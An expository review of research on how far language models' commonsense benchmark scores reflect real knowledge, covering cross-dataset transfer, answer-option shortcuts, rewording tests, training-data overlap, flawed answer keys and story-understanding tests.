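Models trained on one dataset and tested on another always scored lower than models trained on the dataset they were tested on. The relative drop ranged from 20% (trained on SQuAD, tested on TriviaQA) to 83% (trained on TriviaQA, tested on NewsQA), and averaged 42%. The researchers had converted all five datasets to the same answer format, so an unfamiliar format can't be the reason. Yogatama and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, had already found that models that scored well on SQuAD did poorly on other datasets.

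Some of what carried over was a shortcut, relying on words shared by the question and the passage. More of the five models answered a question correctly when this overlap was high, but when the passage held no answer, high overlap also made them more likely to give one anyway. Successful transfer is therefore weak evidence of comprehension if the same shortcut works on both datasets.

The pattern is similar on commonsense benchmarks. Kejriwal and Shen first tested the question in 2020 and returned to it in *An experimental study measuring the generalization of fine-tuned language representation models* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2023). The table gives their 2020 accuracies for all 25 pairs. The last two rows come from experiments on RoBERTa-large by Ma and colleagues (2020).

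| Trained on | Abductive NLI | HellaSwag | PhysicalIQA | SocialIQA | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive NLI | 81.9 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 53.1 | 44.2 |
| HellaSwag | 68.1 | 83.5 | 69.9 | 51.5 | 35.1 |
| PhysicalIQA | 68.0 | 56.4 | 75.6 | 51.0 | 37.1 |
| SocialIQA | 68.8 | 60.4 | 68.7 | 76.9 | 50.8 |
| CycIC | 62.8 | 49.0 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 81.1 |
| No questions | 65.5 | – | 67.6 | 47.3 | – |
| Synthetic questions | 70.5 | – | 72.4 | 63.2 | – |

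The average loss from a swap is 28%. PhysicalIQA lost the least, although Kejriwal and Shen had expected narrow benchmarks like it to lose the most. The number of answer options doesn't explain the pattern either, since SocialIQA, with three, lost more than HellaSwag, with four. Kejriwal and Shen suspect that each model had adapted to biases in its own dataset.

Training RoBERTa-large on another human-written benchmark raised its scores over the untrained baseline by at most 3.3 points on abductive NLI, 2.6 on PhysicalIQA and 5.8 on SocialIQA. Training on CycIC lowered its scores on the first two. Training on synthetic questions produced better results than any of these transfers. These comparisons are rough, because the two groups used different code and may have scored the options differently. SocialIQA also shares its source with many of the synthetic questions. Even so, training on one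 human-written benchmark did little to improve RoBERTa's performance on another.

Shen (2024), in *The Generalization and Robustness of Transformer-Based Language Models on Commonsense Reasoning*, cautions that the study did not cover GPT-style generative models. Shen also trained models on only one benchmark at a time. Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MultiQA*, found that models trained on several reading-comprehension datasets generalise better, and later systems used this approach.

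### Mixing answer formats

In *UnifiedQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) argue that the reasoning needed to answer a question doesn't depend on the answer's format. They trained the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on a mixture of datasets in four formats: extractive, where the model copies words from a passage; abstractive, where it answers in its own words; multiple choice; and yes/no. They then tested the model on 12 datasets left out of training, including CommonsenseQA, and compared it with models trained on only one format.

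| Training formats | CommonsenseQA (%) | Average over 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive only | 62.8 | 38.1 |
| Abstractive only | 59.0 | 45.8 |
| Multiple choice only | 75.9 | 42.3 |
| Yes/no only | 20.8 | 24.2 |
| All four | 76.2 | 60.7 |

UnifiedQA scored 76.2% on CommonsenseQA, about three points below the 79.1% of the best model then trained on that benchmark. Most of its lead in the last column comes from the three yes/no datasets, so the lead is weaker evidence that skill carries over between formats than it looks. On one of those datasets the multiple-choice model scored 2.6%, when random guessing would score about 50%, so it was evidently not answering "yes" or "no". Without the three datasets, the mixed model averages 56.4 and the multiple-choice model 54.4. On CommonsenseQA, training on the other formats added 0.3 points.

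The extractive model's 62.8% is more interesting because the model had no practice at multiple choice, and its training passages came from Wikipedia, which seldom explains everyday matters. Most of the knowledge behind its answers must have come from T5's original training. A model trained on one question format can therefore use what it already knows to answer questions in another. However, the input lists the answer options as text, and copying one of them is close to what the model practised in extractive training.

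The benefit nearly disappears once a model trains on the target benchmark. Starting from UnifiedQA instead of plain T5 raised the fine-tuned score from 78.1% to 79.1% on CommonsenseQA, from 84.9% to 85.7% on WinoGrande and from 88.9% to 89.5% on PhysicalIQA, but made no difference on SocialIQA.

### Reaching the same score with fewer examples

A comparison of final scores can miss a benefit of this kind, because earlier practice may mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs. Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, designed the cost-equivalent curve to measure this saving. Let $f_c(n)$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model after training on $n$ examples from the target benchmark, and $f_t(m)$ the accuracy of a model that has also trained on other benchmarks and has had $m$ target examples. The curve gives the $m$ at which the two are equally accurate:

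$$g(n) = f_t^{-1}(f_c(n))$$

If $g(n)$ is smaller than $n$, training on the other benchmarks has reduced the number of target examples needed. A model also trained on RAINBOW, a set of six commonsense benchmarks, needed only about 5,000 CommonsenseQA examples to match the accuracy the ordinary model reached with about 10,000. A model also trained on GLUE, a collection of general language tests, needed more than 10,000.

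RAINBOW consists of abductive NLI, HellaSwag, PhysicalIQA, SocialIQA, WinoGrande and CosmosQA, which asks about everyday narratives. The best method was usually to train on five of them and then on the sixth alone. When all of the sixth benchmark's training examples were used, this raised T5-large's accuracy by 0.2 points on HellaSwag, 2.0 on PhysicalIQA and between 1.3 and 1.7 on the rest. General language tests sometimes helped nearly as much. On abductive NLI, SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, raised accuracy by 1.3 points, compared with 1.7 for the commonsense benchmarks. T5's original training had already included both GLUE and SuperGLUE, which probably reduced how much more they could help.

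A model that needs fewer examples may have already learned everyday knowledge, or only how to take a multiple-choice test. Two other results from Lourie and colleagues favour the second explanation. Training T5 to complete bare facts from ATOMIC and ConceptNet clearly helped only on SocialIQA. They suggest that the facts failed to help elsewhere because they were not in question format, or because completing a fact means producing text rather than choosing an answer. Training on RAINBOW also did not help on JOCI, a commonsense task that requires a rating on an ordered scale.

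UNICORN, the final system, is an 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on all six commonsense benchmarks in RAINBOW. It reached 79.3% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning. UnifiedQA, which started from the same T5 model but was trained on questions about reading passages and school science, reached 79.1%. Training on commonsense questions therefore helped about as much on CommonsenseQA as training on general question answering.

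### Holding out whole clusters of tasks

In 2021, two groups set a harder test by sorting their datasets into clusters of similar tasks and removing an entire cluster from training before testing on it. Otherwise, a model trained on HellaSwag, for example, would already have been trained on the kind of task found in a similar benchmark.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote instructions for 62 datasets, such as a request to translate a sentence into French, and trained a language model with 137 billion parameters to follow them. This method is called instruction tuning, and they named the resulting model FLAN. They grouped the datasets into 12 clusters and, for each cluster they wanted to test, trained a separate copy of the model on the other clusters. When they tested the commonsense cluster, they also left reading comprehension that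 depends on common sense out of the training data.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained a single 11-billion-parameter model, T0, and held out four kinds of task from its training. These included sentence completion, such as choosing the ending of a story, and working out what a pronoun or blank refers to, as in WinoGrande.

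The table gives accuracy in percent before and after instruction tuning. In Story Cloze, the model chooses between two endings to a short story, and in COPA, it chooses between two possible causes or effects of an event. Random guessing gets 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on the others.

| Test | FLAN, before | FLAN, after | T0, before | T0, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | 79.5 | 92.2 | 48.9 | 94.7 |
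| COPA | 90.0 | 90.6 | 55.0 | 90.8 |
| HellaSwag | 57.0 | 56.4 | 27.7 | 33.7 |
| WinoGrande | 68.3 | 67.3 | 50.7 | 60.5 |

FLAN gained nearly 13 points on Story Cloze and almost nothing on the other three. The researchers found that tuning helped on only three of seven commonsense and reference tasks. They explain that these tasks amount to continuing a text, which a language model already does without instructions. Results on CosmosQA, which poses its problems as questions, fit this explanation. FLAN scored 58.4%, while the original model scored 33.8% even with solved examples in its prompt. If tuning had taught the model more about everyday life, its scores on HellaSwag and COPA should have improved too.

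T0's gains are much larger, but T0 started from a model that did no better than chance with the same prompts. On COPA, the model FLAN was built from already scored 90.0% with prompts that suited it, while T0 reached that level only after training. The two models differ in size and design, so this isn't proof, but T0's training probably taught it more about responding to a request than about causes and effects. T0's HellaSwag score also depends heavily on wording. The same trained model rose from 33.7% to 57.9% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompts.

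Wei and colleagues tested the role of instructions by training a model on the same data without them, then testing it with instructions. It averaged 37.3 on four held-out clusters, none of them commonsense, compared with 55.2 for FLAN, so the data alone were evidently not enough. Model size also mattered, since FLAN's tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse on held-out tasks. T0's smaller version, with 3 billion, still rose to 85.1% on Story Cloze, so the size at which tuning starts to help depends on the model and the prompts.

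T0 was also tested on LAMBADA, where a model must supply the missing last word of a passage without being given options. Instruction tuning raised accuracy from 10.7% to 40.5% with the version of the text and the prompt that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. T0 had therefore learned more than how to choose from a list. The gain need not involve common sense, because T0's training included many exercises in finding an answer in a passage.

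### What a held-out benchmark can still share with training

Holding out a cluster removes only the tasks researchers assigned to it. Sanh and colleagues grouped tasks by format because they found it hard to separate common sense from other skills. T0 was therefore trained on SocialIQA, CosmosQA and a version of CommonsenseQA with explanations before it was tested on Story Cloze, where it scored 94.7%. This result is little evidence of whether a model can do without commonsense practice, but it is reasonable evidence that such practice, or the test-taking skill it brings, carries over from answering questions to choosing story endings.

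FLAN's commonsense test is stricter in this respect, but not completely strict, because WinoGrande was in a different cluster and so stayed in training when Wei and colleagues tested Story Cloze. Both groups also tested story completion as a choice between given endings, so the gain on Story Cloze is a gain in recognising a good ending and may not extend to writing one.

The six benchmarks in RAINBOW also share an author, Yejin Choi, who co-authored the UNICORN study too. All six except CosmosQA went through adversarial filtering, in which a program discards questions that a model finds too easy. Questions made with the same methods tend to share patterns, and a model that learns those patterns on five benchmarks can use them on the sixth. RAINBOW's savings on its own benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence than its saving on CommonsenseQA, which was built differently, although it is also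 multiple choice.

Some benchmarks overlap in their source text. Two of UnifiedQA's 12 "unseen" datasets are reworded versions of BoolQ, a yes/no dataset that was in its training mixture. They test whether the model can cope with small changes, but are weak evidence of how it handles new material. In Sen and Saffari's study, four of the five datasets draw on Wikipedia, while NewsQA uses CNN articles. The three largest losses all occurred when models trained on Wikipedia text were tested on NewsQA. But a model trained on SQuAD, which also uses Wikipedia, lost only 32% on NewsQA, so shared source text explains at most part of the pattern.

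Test text can appear in a model's pretraining data. Sanh and colleagues found matches for 912 of 10,000 HellaSwag examples in the web text used to pretrain T5. Wei and colleagues found that 93 of 1,838 PhysicalIQA questions had both the goal and a solution in FLAN's pretraining text. Holding out a cluster of tasks from later training doesn't remove this overlap.

### Practice on mathematics

Since 2025, research on transfer has turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that end in a right answer. Much of this work uses mathematics because a program can check the answers. Mathematics also has an advantage over the earlier experiments for studying common sense, because its problems share little everyday knowledge with commonsense benchmarks and usually have no answer options. If training on mathematics improved a model's common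 sense, shared facts or multiple-choice habits would not easily explain the gain.

The results of *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) are discouraging. Models trained on mathematics kept improving on new mathematics problems, both easy and hard, but barely improved on writing code or on science questions. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles. None of these tasks tests common sense, though, and training that doesn't improve a model's code might still make it better at weighing everyday possibilities.

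Other researchers have tested a wider range of tasks. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) includes CommonsenseQA among its tests outside mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems and tests them on coding, knowledge, planning and general abilities. In October 2026, that paper still described how far gains transfer beyond the training domain as "actively debated".

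## Can a model choose the right answer without the knowledge being tested?

If the same shortcut works on several benchmarks, a model can do well on all of them without the knowledge they are meant to test. Researchers look for these shortcuts by hiding part of each question, rewording it, searching the training text for similar sentences, or rechecking the official answers.

### Four routes to an undeserved point

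A model can sometimes infer the right answer from the options alone. One question in ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, is which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only the options. It correctly chose the car engine, reasoning that the other objects belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a right answer, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

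A model can also choose the right answer by word association. In one Winograd puzzle, Sam tries to paint shepherds with sheep, but "they" end up looking more like golfers. A reader who imagines the painting knows that "they" are the shepherds. A model might only need to notice that "golfers" and "shepherds" are both words for people. In the twin version, "they" look more like dogs, and the answer is the sheep, so matching the two animal words works again. Twin sentences don't prevent this shortcut when the changed word is itself a clue. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) examined whether high scores on such puzzles show that a system has common sense. The 2018 team found that 13.5% of the Winograd puzzles may be open to word association, according to Emami, Trischler and colleagues in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020).

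Training text can also contain a sentence very similar to the test item. In another puzzle, a man couldn't lift his son because "he" was so heavy. Emami and colleagues found a sentence in the training text about a man who couldn't lift something "because it was so heavy". A model can copy the pattern that the heavy thing is whatever somebody couldn't lift, without any wider understanding of weight.

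Lastly, the answer key can be flawed. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a SocialIQA question in which Tracy takes Jesse's students on a field trip and pays for everyone. The options describe Tracy as giving, selfish or very generous. Both "giving" and "very generous" fit, but only one is marked correct. A model that understands the situation may therefore be marked wrong, while one that picks randomly between the two positive descriptions has an even chance of being marked right.

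### Answering without the question

A partial-input baseline is a model's score when part of the input needed to work out the answer is left out. Hoffmann and colleagues measured it for Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters and no training on commonsense benchmarks. As in earlier zero-shot tests, they scored each option by average log probability, here averaged over only the option's own words, given the question. For the baseline they left out the question, so the score reflected only how probable an option such as "very generous" was as a piece of text. If the options contained no clues, accuracy should be no better than guessing. The last column below shows how much of Gopher's lead over guessing remained without the question.

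| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | Options only (%) | Question and options (%) | Share of lead kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysicalIQA | 50 | 73.2 | 80.5 | 76 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 57.0 | 79.1 | 59 |
| SocialIQA | 33 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 18 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 50.8 | 71.1 | 4 |

The problem therefore varies greatly between benchmarks. A PhysicalIQA score of 80.5% looks impressive compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but much less so compared with 73.2%.

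Larger models were better at choosing the right answer without seeing the question. The options-only score on HellaSwag rose from 25.8% for the smallest Gopher model, with 44 million parameters, to 57.0% for the largest. Some of the improvement with size that looks like common sense is therefore improvement at recognizing likely options. But the advantage from seeing the question also grew with size, from 2.2 points to 22.1 on HellaSwag, from 2.8 to 20.3 on WinoGrande, and only from 2.4 to 7.3 on PhysicalIQA.

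Gopher scored 36.3% on SocialIQA, well below the 45.5% that Sap and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored with the situation and question hidden. Their model had trained on the benchmark's examples, so it could learn the habits of the people who wrote the answers. Zero-shot testing seems to have prevented this, at least on this benchmark.

It doesn't help as much on HellaSwag, whose options differ in ways that any good language model can detect. The right endings come from video captions and how-to articles, while an early GPT model wrote the wrong ones. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash examine all 10,042 validation questions and compared a sample of its judgments with people's. In 85.1% of the questions, at least one wrong ending contained something utterly implausible, such as advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl,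 vinyl, or vinyl seats". Wrong endings had grammatical errors or typos in 68.6% of the questions, and right endings did in 24.1%.

Removing the question from HellaSwag lowered the models' accuracy. Qwen 2.5, a model with 32 billion parameters, got about 92% right when it saw the question and all the options together, and 70% when it saw only the options. OLMo 2, a model of the same size, fell from 86% to 50%. This loss is a better guide to the question's role than the share of predictions that stayed the same, which was about 68%. The researchers go too far when they conclude from that share that the question plays no decisive role in most of HellaSwag, because a model may reach the same answer in a different way when it can see the question.

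Ten models all answered the same 18% of the questions correctly without seeing them. Ten random guessers would all be right on about one question in a million. All ten models were wrong on another 25% of the questions, compared with 6% for ten random guessers. Luck can't explain these results, so the models share preferences among the options, and these preferences sometimes lead to wrong answers. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since the models repeated many of their wrong answers too.

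Chizhov and colleagues also tested Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on newer and older benchmarks. Without the question, its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 77.1% on PhysicalIQA. It fell less on the English part of Global PIQA, from 84.6% to 79.7%, even though people had checked and corrected that benchmark by hand. On WinoGrande its accuracy fell to chance, but it was already close to chance with the question, at 58.9%.

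### Working out the missing question

A model can still use common sense to choose the right answer without seeing the question. In an example from *HellaSwag* (2019), one wrong ending advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. Anyone who knows how traffic lights work can reject this without reading the question. Likewise, blowing into a tin can and closing it with a rubber band is a poor idea whatever the goal, so part of Gopher's 73.2% on PhysicalIQA may reflect physical knowledge. By contrast, a model can reject the car seat with four kinds of vinyl for its wording alone.

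In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) considered a more elaborate strategy, where a model infers the hidden question from the options and then answers it. They tested four models on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, a set of mostly academic questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, the models did significantly better with the options alone than they would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest margin was 33 points, for LLaMA 2 on HellaSwag.

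The researchers first tested whether the models had simply memorised the answers, by showing each question with the right option printed four times, or with no options at all. A model could then beat the baseline only by remembering the correct letter, and the models almost never did. Next, the researchers asked the models to judge each option on its own. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw the options together, so they were evidently comparing options as well as favouring certain phrases.

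Balepur and colleagues tested whether models infer the missing question from the options. They had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. This worked about as well as answering from the options directly. The researchers examined 50 ARC cases in which LLaMA 2 had reached the right answer this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the model's question, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. In 50 cases where LLaMA 2 reached a wrong answer, it never recovered the original question. The researchers conclude that inferring the question explains some, but not all, of the options-only score.

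Their 2025 study covered 12 newer models, including GPT-5, which got 55.7% of ARC right from the options alone. When models were given the question, writing out their reasoning before answering improved accuracy in 27 of 36 tests. Without the question, it helped in only 15 of 36. The researchers sorted 180 pieces of reasoning written without the question on ARC by strategy. The models used some shallow clues, but also recalled facts, ruled out false options and guessed at the question. Their guesses matched the original question 83% of the time when they chose the right option, compared with 9% when they chose a wrong one.

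A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues treat such reasoning as soft evidence after running three checks. In one, they planted obvious clues to see whether the models mentioned them. They also can't rule out that some models had seen the questions in training.

Inferring the question is more useful on ARC than on some commonsense benchmarks. A model can easily tell from the answer options "giving", "selfish" and "very generous" that the question is about a person's character, but the right answer depends on what the person did. This may be why Gopher scored barely above chance on SocialIQA without the situation.

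A shortcut result therefore weakens a score as evidence of knowledge, but doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. A high score is informative only if a model without the knowledge would probably have scored much lower. If a model can score 77% from the answer options alone, only nine points of an 86% score clearly depend on the question. The model may still have used real knowledge to get the other 77.

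### Changing the words

Another approach keeps the knowledge the same and changes how the test expresses it. In *RICA*, Zhou, Khanna and colleagues (2020) started from general rules, such as that a smaller object can fit into a larger one. They wrote each rule as a logical formula and turned it into sentences with varied wording. For example, "A is more likely to fit into B" became "A is less likely to contain B". They replaced A and B with invented names so a model couldn't rely on remembered facts about familiar objects. In one item, a prindag is lighter than a fluberg, and the model has to choose whether the prindag should float "more" or "less".

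People got 91.7% of a sample right. BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and two other models got about 50%, which is what guessing would give. Whatever the rule, the models favoured words such as "more" and "easier" over "less" and "harder", which are about a fifth as common in English. A model with this habit gets the prindag item right without knowing anything about floating, but gets the reversed item wrong.

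Replacing the invented names with common first names in 4,800 items about people changed little, so the names did not cause the poor results. Training helped only with familiar wording. After training on thousands of RICA sentences, RoBERTa got 80% or more of the machine-made test sentences right. On 1,600 sentences that people had reworded more freely, it stayed near 50%, even with 80,000 training examples.

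Jiang, Ilievski and Ma (2023), in *Transferring Procedural Knowledge across Commonsense Tasks*, list a RICA score for the RoBERTa model that Ma and colleagues had trained on 692,000 synthetic questions:

| Model | RICA score (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.7 |
| RoBERTa before the synthetic questions | 50.3 |
| RoBERTa after the synthetic questions | 51.7 |
| Supervised model | 52.3 |
| Best model trained on stories | 57.5 |

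The synthetic questions raised the same model's CommonsenseQA score by 22 points but its RICA score by only 1.4. The small gain on RICA is weaker evidence against general common sense than it seems, because even the supervised model hardly did better than chance. A test on which direct practice has so little effect would probably also miss a modest gain in common sense. However, the best score came from a model trained to tell plausible stories from implausible ones, which suggests that RICA can detect some improvement. All of these models are small by current standards, so the scores don't show how GPT-5 would do.

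*WinoWhat* applies the same idea to larger models. Gevers and colleagues reworded the WinoGrande validation questions so that the blank comes at the end. For instance, "Robert had less time to get ready" might become "the one with less time to get ready was Robert". Five language models drafted the paraphrases, and the researchers checked them and corrected 433 by hand. They also paraphrased 100 of the original Winograd puzzles.

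| Model | WinoGrande (%) | Reworded (%) | Winograd sample (%) | Reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 78 | 70 | 88 | 66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 68 | 86 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66 | 56 | 76 | 51 |
| OPT 66B | 69 | 58 | 82 | 58 |
| Pythia 12B | 63 | 52 | 79 | 49 |

Every model scored lower on the reworded questions, and Pythia 12B fell almost to chance. Gevers and colleagues take the drop as a sign that WinoGrande overstates models' reasoning ability.

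However, the scoring changed along with the wording. In the original version, the researchers filled in each name and measured the probability of the words after it. In the reworded version nothing follows the blank, so they measured the probability of the name itself, and how common each name is can then affect the model's answer. Gevers and colleagues consider the new method the better measure of whether a model has understood the sentence, and suggest that the change in scoring may explain the drop. The experiment can't separate the effect of wording from that of scoring.

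Gevers and Daelemans later tested 23 models, including the newer Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, on both versions. WinoWhat was the only one of four reworked benchmarks that substantially changed the models' ranking, but it didn't predict performance on other tasks any better.

Chizhov and colleagues instead replaced the right option with "none of the above", which a model should choose if it knows that the remaining options are wrong. Gemma 3 12B switched to it on only 5% to 8% of the questions it had answered correctly before. This suggests that it often knew which option was best without knowing that the others were wrong. The researchers add that some of the other options may have been acceptable, and a model may also be less likely to choose "none of the above" because the phrase is so unlike a normal answer.

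### How much depends on the training text?

Emami and colleagues searched BERT's and RoBERTa's training text for sentences similar to Winograd-style puzzles. They reduced each puzzle to its two main predicates, such as "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy", and looked for sentences with both in the same order, no more than ten words apart. The table compares accuracy on puzzles with at least one match and puzzles with none. DPR is a set of similar puzzles written by students.

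| Model and puzzles | With a match (%) | Without a match (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Winograd | 79.2 | 69.5 | 9.7 |
| BERT, DPR | 86.9 | 83.9 | 3.0 |
| BERT, WinoGrande | 59.1 | 53.7 | 5.4 |
| RoBERTa, Winograd | 91.7 | 85.7 | 6.0 |
| RoBERTa, DPR | 94.1 | 91.8 | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa, WinoGrande | 55.8 | 50.6 | 5.2 |

Both models did better when their training text contained something similar, but these matches explain only a small part of their high scores. RoBERTa still got 85.7% of the unmatched Winograd puzzles right. There were only 21 of these, so it missed three, and one more right answer would have removed most of the difference.

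Exact copies of the puzzles did not help. A copy of the sentence about the man and his son leaves "he" as ambiguous as in the test. A sentence in which Tom couldn't lift Melissa because "she" was so heavy is more useful, since "she" shows that Melissa was the heavy one. A language model would acquire common sense by learning from such sentences, so doing this is hardly cheating. It becomes a shortcut when the model can apply the pattern only to sentences that look the same.

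This complicates the WinoWhat results. LLaMA 2 70B lost 22 points on reworded Winograd puzzles but only 8 on reworded WinoGrande questions, and WinoWhat links the difference to the many Winograd puzzles that appear in web text. One large training collection contains 58.2% of them. If copies without answers don't help, the advantage on the original wording may come from pages that also explain the solution. Memorisation seems to matter little on WinoGrande, since the largest Pythia model lost 11 points even though its training text contained none of the validation questions.

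Overlap in vocabulary is much harder to avoid than copied questions. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured it as

$$\text{UCE} = -\sum_{w} Q(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

where $Q(w)$ is the share of a benchmark's words that are the word $w$, and $P(w)$ is that word's share of the training text. The value is low when words that are common in the benchmark are also common in training. If "rope" makes up 1% of a benchmark's words, for example, doubling its share of the training text lowers its term in the sum by 0.01.

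The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch on up to four collections of web text. On all ten benchmarks they tested, models trained on collections with lower UCE were more accurate. The collections also differ in other ways, so this was only a correlation. The researchers therefore kept between 20% and 80% of the documents in a single collection, choosing those whose words best matched seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag and PhysicalIQA. They trained each new model on the same amount of text. Models trained on closer matches did better on the seven benchmarks, gaining about 14 percentage points for each one-unit drop in UCE.

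Average accuracy on four other benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, showed no such trend. If better-matched text had given the models more general common sense, accuracy on those two should have risen as well, unless a gain on one of them is hidden in the average. Still, matching words may not be just a shortcut, because text with PhysicalIQA's vocabulary is probably about tools and household jobs, and the model may learn useful things about them.

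Developers now routinely search training data for copied test questions. *FLUX* (2026) reports overlap with benchmarks in 243 of about 62 million documents, 73 of them with HellaSwag and one with SocialIQA. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models from November 2026, reports matches in at most 0.026% of documents in any part of its training data. Such low figures can mislead because a benchmark is tiny compared with the training text, and a few documents can contain many of its questions. The K2-Horizon developers acknowledge that their search also misses translated and paraphrased questions. Neither search measures the vocabulary overlap that Kim and colleagues studied.

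### When the answer key is wrong

Chizhov and colleagues audited HellaSwag and found that 1.1% of the questions had a wrong official answer and 8.0% had more than one correct option. SocialIQA may have a larger problem. Mousavi and colleagues (2026) removed problematic questions from its validation set, and the version that Gevers and Daelemans used keeps about 1,300 of roughly 2,000 questions. A question can be problematic without having a wrong official answer, so this doesn't mean that a third of the official answers are wrong. The filtering left the ranking of models largely unchanged.

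Some disagreements about an answer have no correct resolution. Gevers and Daelemans note that official answers can conflict with people's preferences or vary between populations, citing, among other work, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting's (2026) large study of commonsense knowledge in people and language models. If one group of people would call Tracy "giving" and another "very generous", a single official answer reflects whichever judgment the benchmark's makers adopted.

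Such questions limit how high a model can score through knowledge alone. A model that always picked an acceptable ending on HellaSwag, choosing at random when two were acceptable, would lose 1.1 points to wrong official answers and about 4 to the ambiguous questions. It would score about 95%, roughly the accuracy that HellaSwag's makers expected of people. To score much higher, it would have to be lucky or guess which acceptable ending the answer key marks as correct. The difference in style between human and machine writing could help it guess.

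## Does question-answering skill carry over to understanding stories?

In 2022, Zhang, Ilievski and colleagues listed more realistic tests for zero-shot models, starting with story understanding. Readers of a story need the same everyday knowledge that the benchmarks test, but they have to apply it to several connected events, usually without a list of possible answers. Most of the story tests that researchers have since given these models do list possible answers, however, which makes the results harder to interpret.

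### Choosing the right ending

*A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Story Cloze Test, in which a model reads four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. In one item, Jim gets a credit card in college and buys everything with it because he has no job. After graduating, he owes $10,000 and realises that he was foolish. In one ending he makes a plan to repay the money, and in the other he opens another credit card. Choosing the plan requires knowing that people who regret a debt usually try to reduce it.

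The stories come from ROCStories, a collection of about 49,000 five-sentence stories about everyday life. Crowd workers read the first four sentences of a story and wrote a right and a wrong ending, each of which had to make sense on its own. Three other workers rated every completed story, and the researchers kept only the 3,742 items on which all three agreed. People score 100% on the test because this filter removed the items they might dispute. The best of the first models scored 58.5%, and always picking the first ending scored 51.3%.

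The filter left clues in the writing. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017) describes a program that chose the right ending 72.4% of the time using only the style of the two endings, without the story. The workers evidently wrote differently when they had to invent a wrong ending.

Jiang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training on synthetic questions helps with stories. They tested the RoBERTa-large model that Ma and colleagues had trained on 692,000 such questions, using two benchmarks it had not been trained on. The training raised accuracy from 70.2% to 89.7% on the Story Cloze Test and from 49.5% to 68.5% on CODAH, where a model picks the most sensible of four ways to complete a text.

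These gains are nearly as large as the 22 points the same training added on CommonsenseQA. The synthetic questions were about single facts and contained no five-sentence stories, so the model had learned something that works beyond them. But both new tests are multiple-choice, and the model scored their options just as it had in training. We can't tell from these results whether it got better at understanding stories or at ranking options.

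Abductive NLI gives some reason to favour ranking. It is also a story test, but with the middle missing instead of the end, and the same training raised accuracy by only 5 points. A model that had become much better at understanding stories should have improved a lot on both. One likely reason it didn't is that abductive NLI was filtered to remove questions a model could easily answer, which leaves fewer wrong answers that are easy to spot. Jiang and colleagues didn't test their model on the Story Cloze endings without the stories, so it is unknown how much of the 89.7% accuracy depends on reading them.

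### From a choice to the reasons for it

A model's choice between two stories says little about how it chose. In TRIP, a test from Storks, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics*, the model also has to justify its choice. One example has two versions. In both, Ann sits in a chair, unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil and opens a book. In version A she then writes in the book, and in version B she hears the telephone ring. The model has to answer at three levels, or tiers:

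1. Which story is plausible? Version A.
2. Which sentences conflict in the other story? The second, in which Ann unplugs the telephone, and the fifth, in which it rings.
3. Which physical states explain the conflict? The telephone has no power after the second sentence, but it needs power to ring in the fifth.

Accuracy is the share of story pairs for which the model gets the first tier right. Consistency is the share for which it gets the first two right, and verifiability the share for which it gets all three. The three scores can therefore only fall or stay level:

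$$\text{accuracy} \geq \text{consistency} \geq \text{verifiability}$$

A model that chooses the right story for the right reasons should have three nearly equal scores. A large drop between scores means that many of the model's right choices lack valid support.

Crowd workers wrote 675 plausible stories about household events, and other workers replaced one sentence in each to make the story physically impossible. The new sentence had to make sense on its own, which ruled out sentences such as "Tom ate the spoon". The researchers then labelled 20 physical attributes, such as whether an object is wet, powered or in pieces, before and after every sentence.

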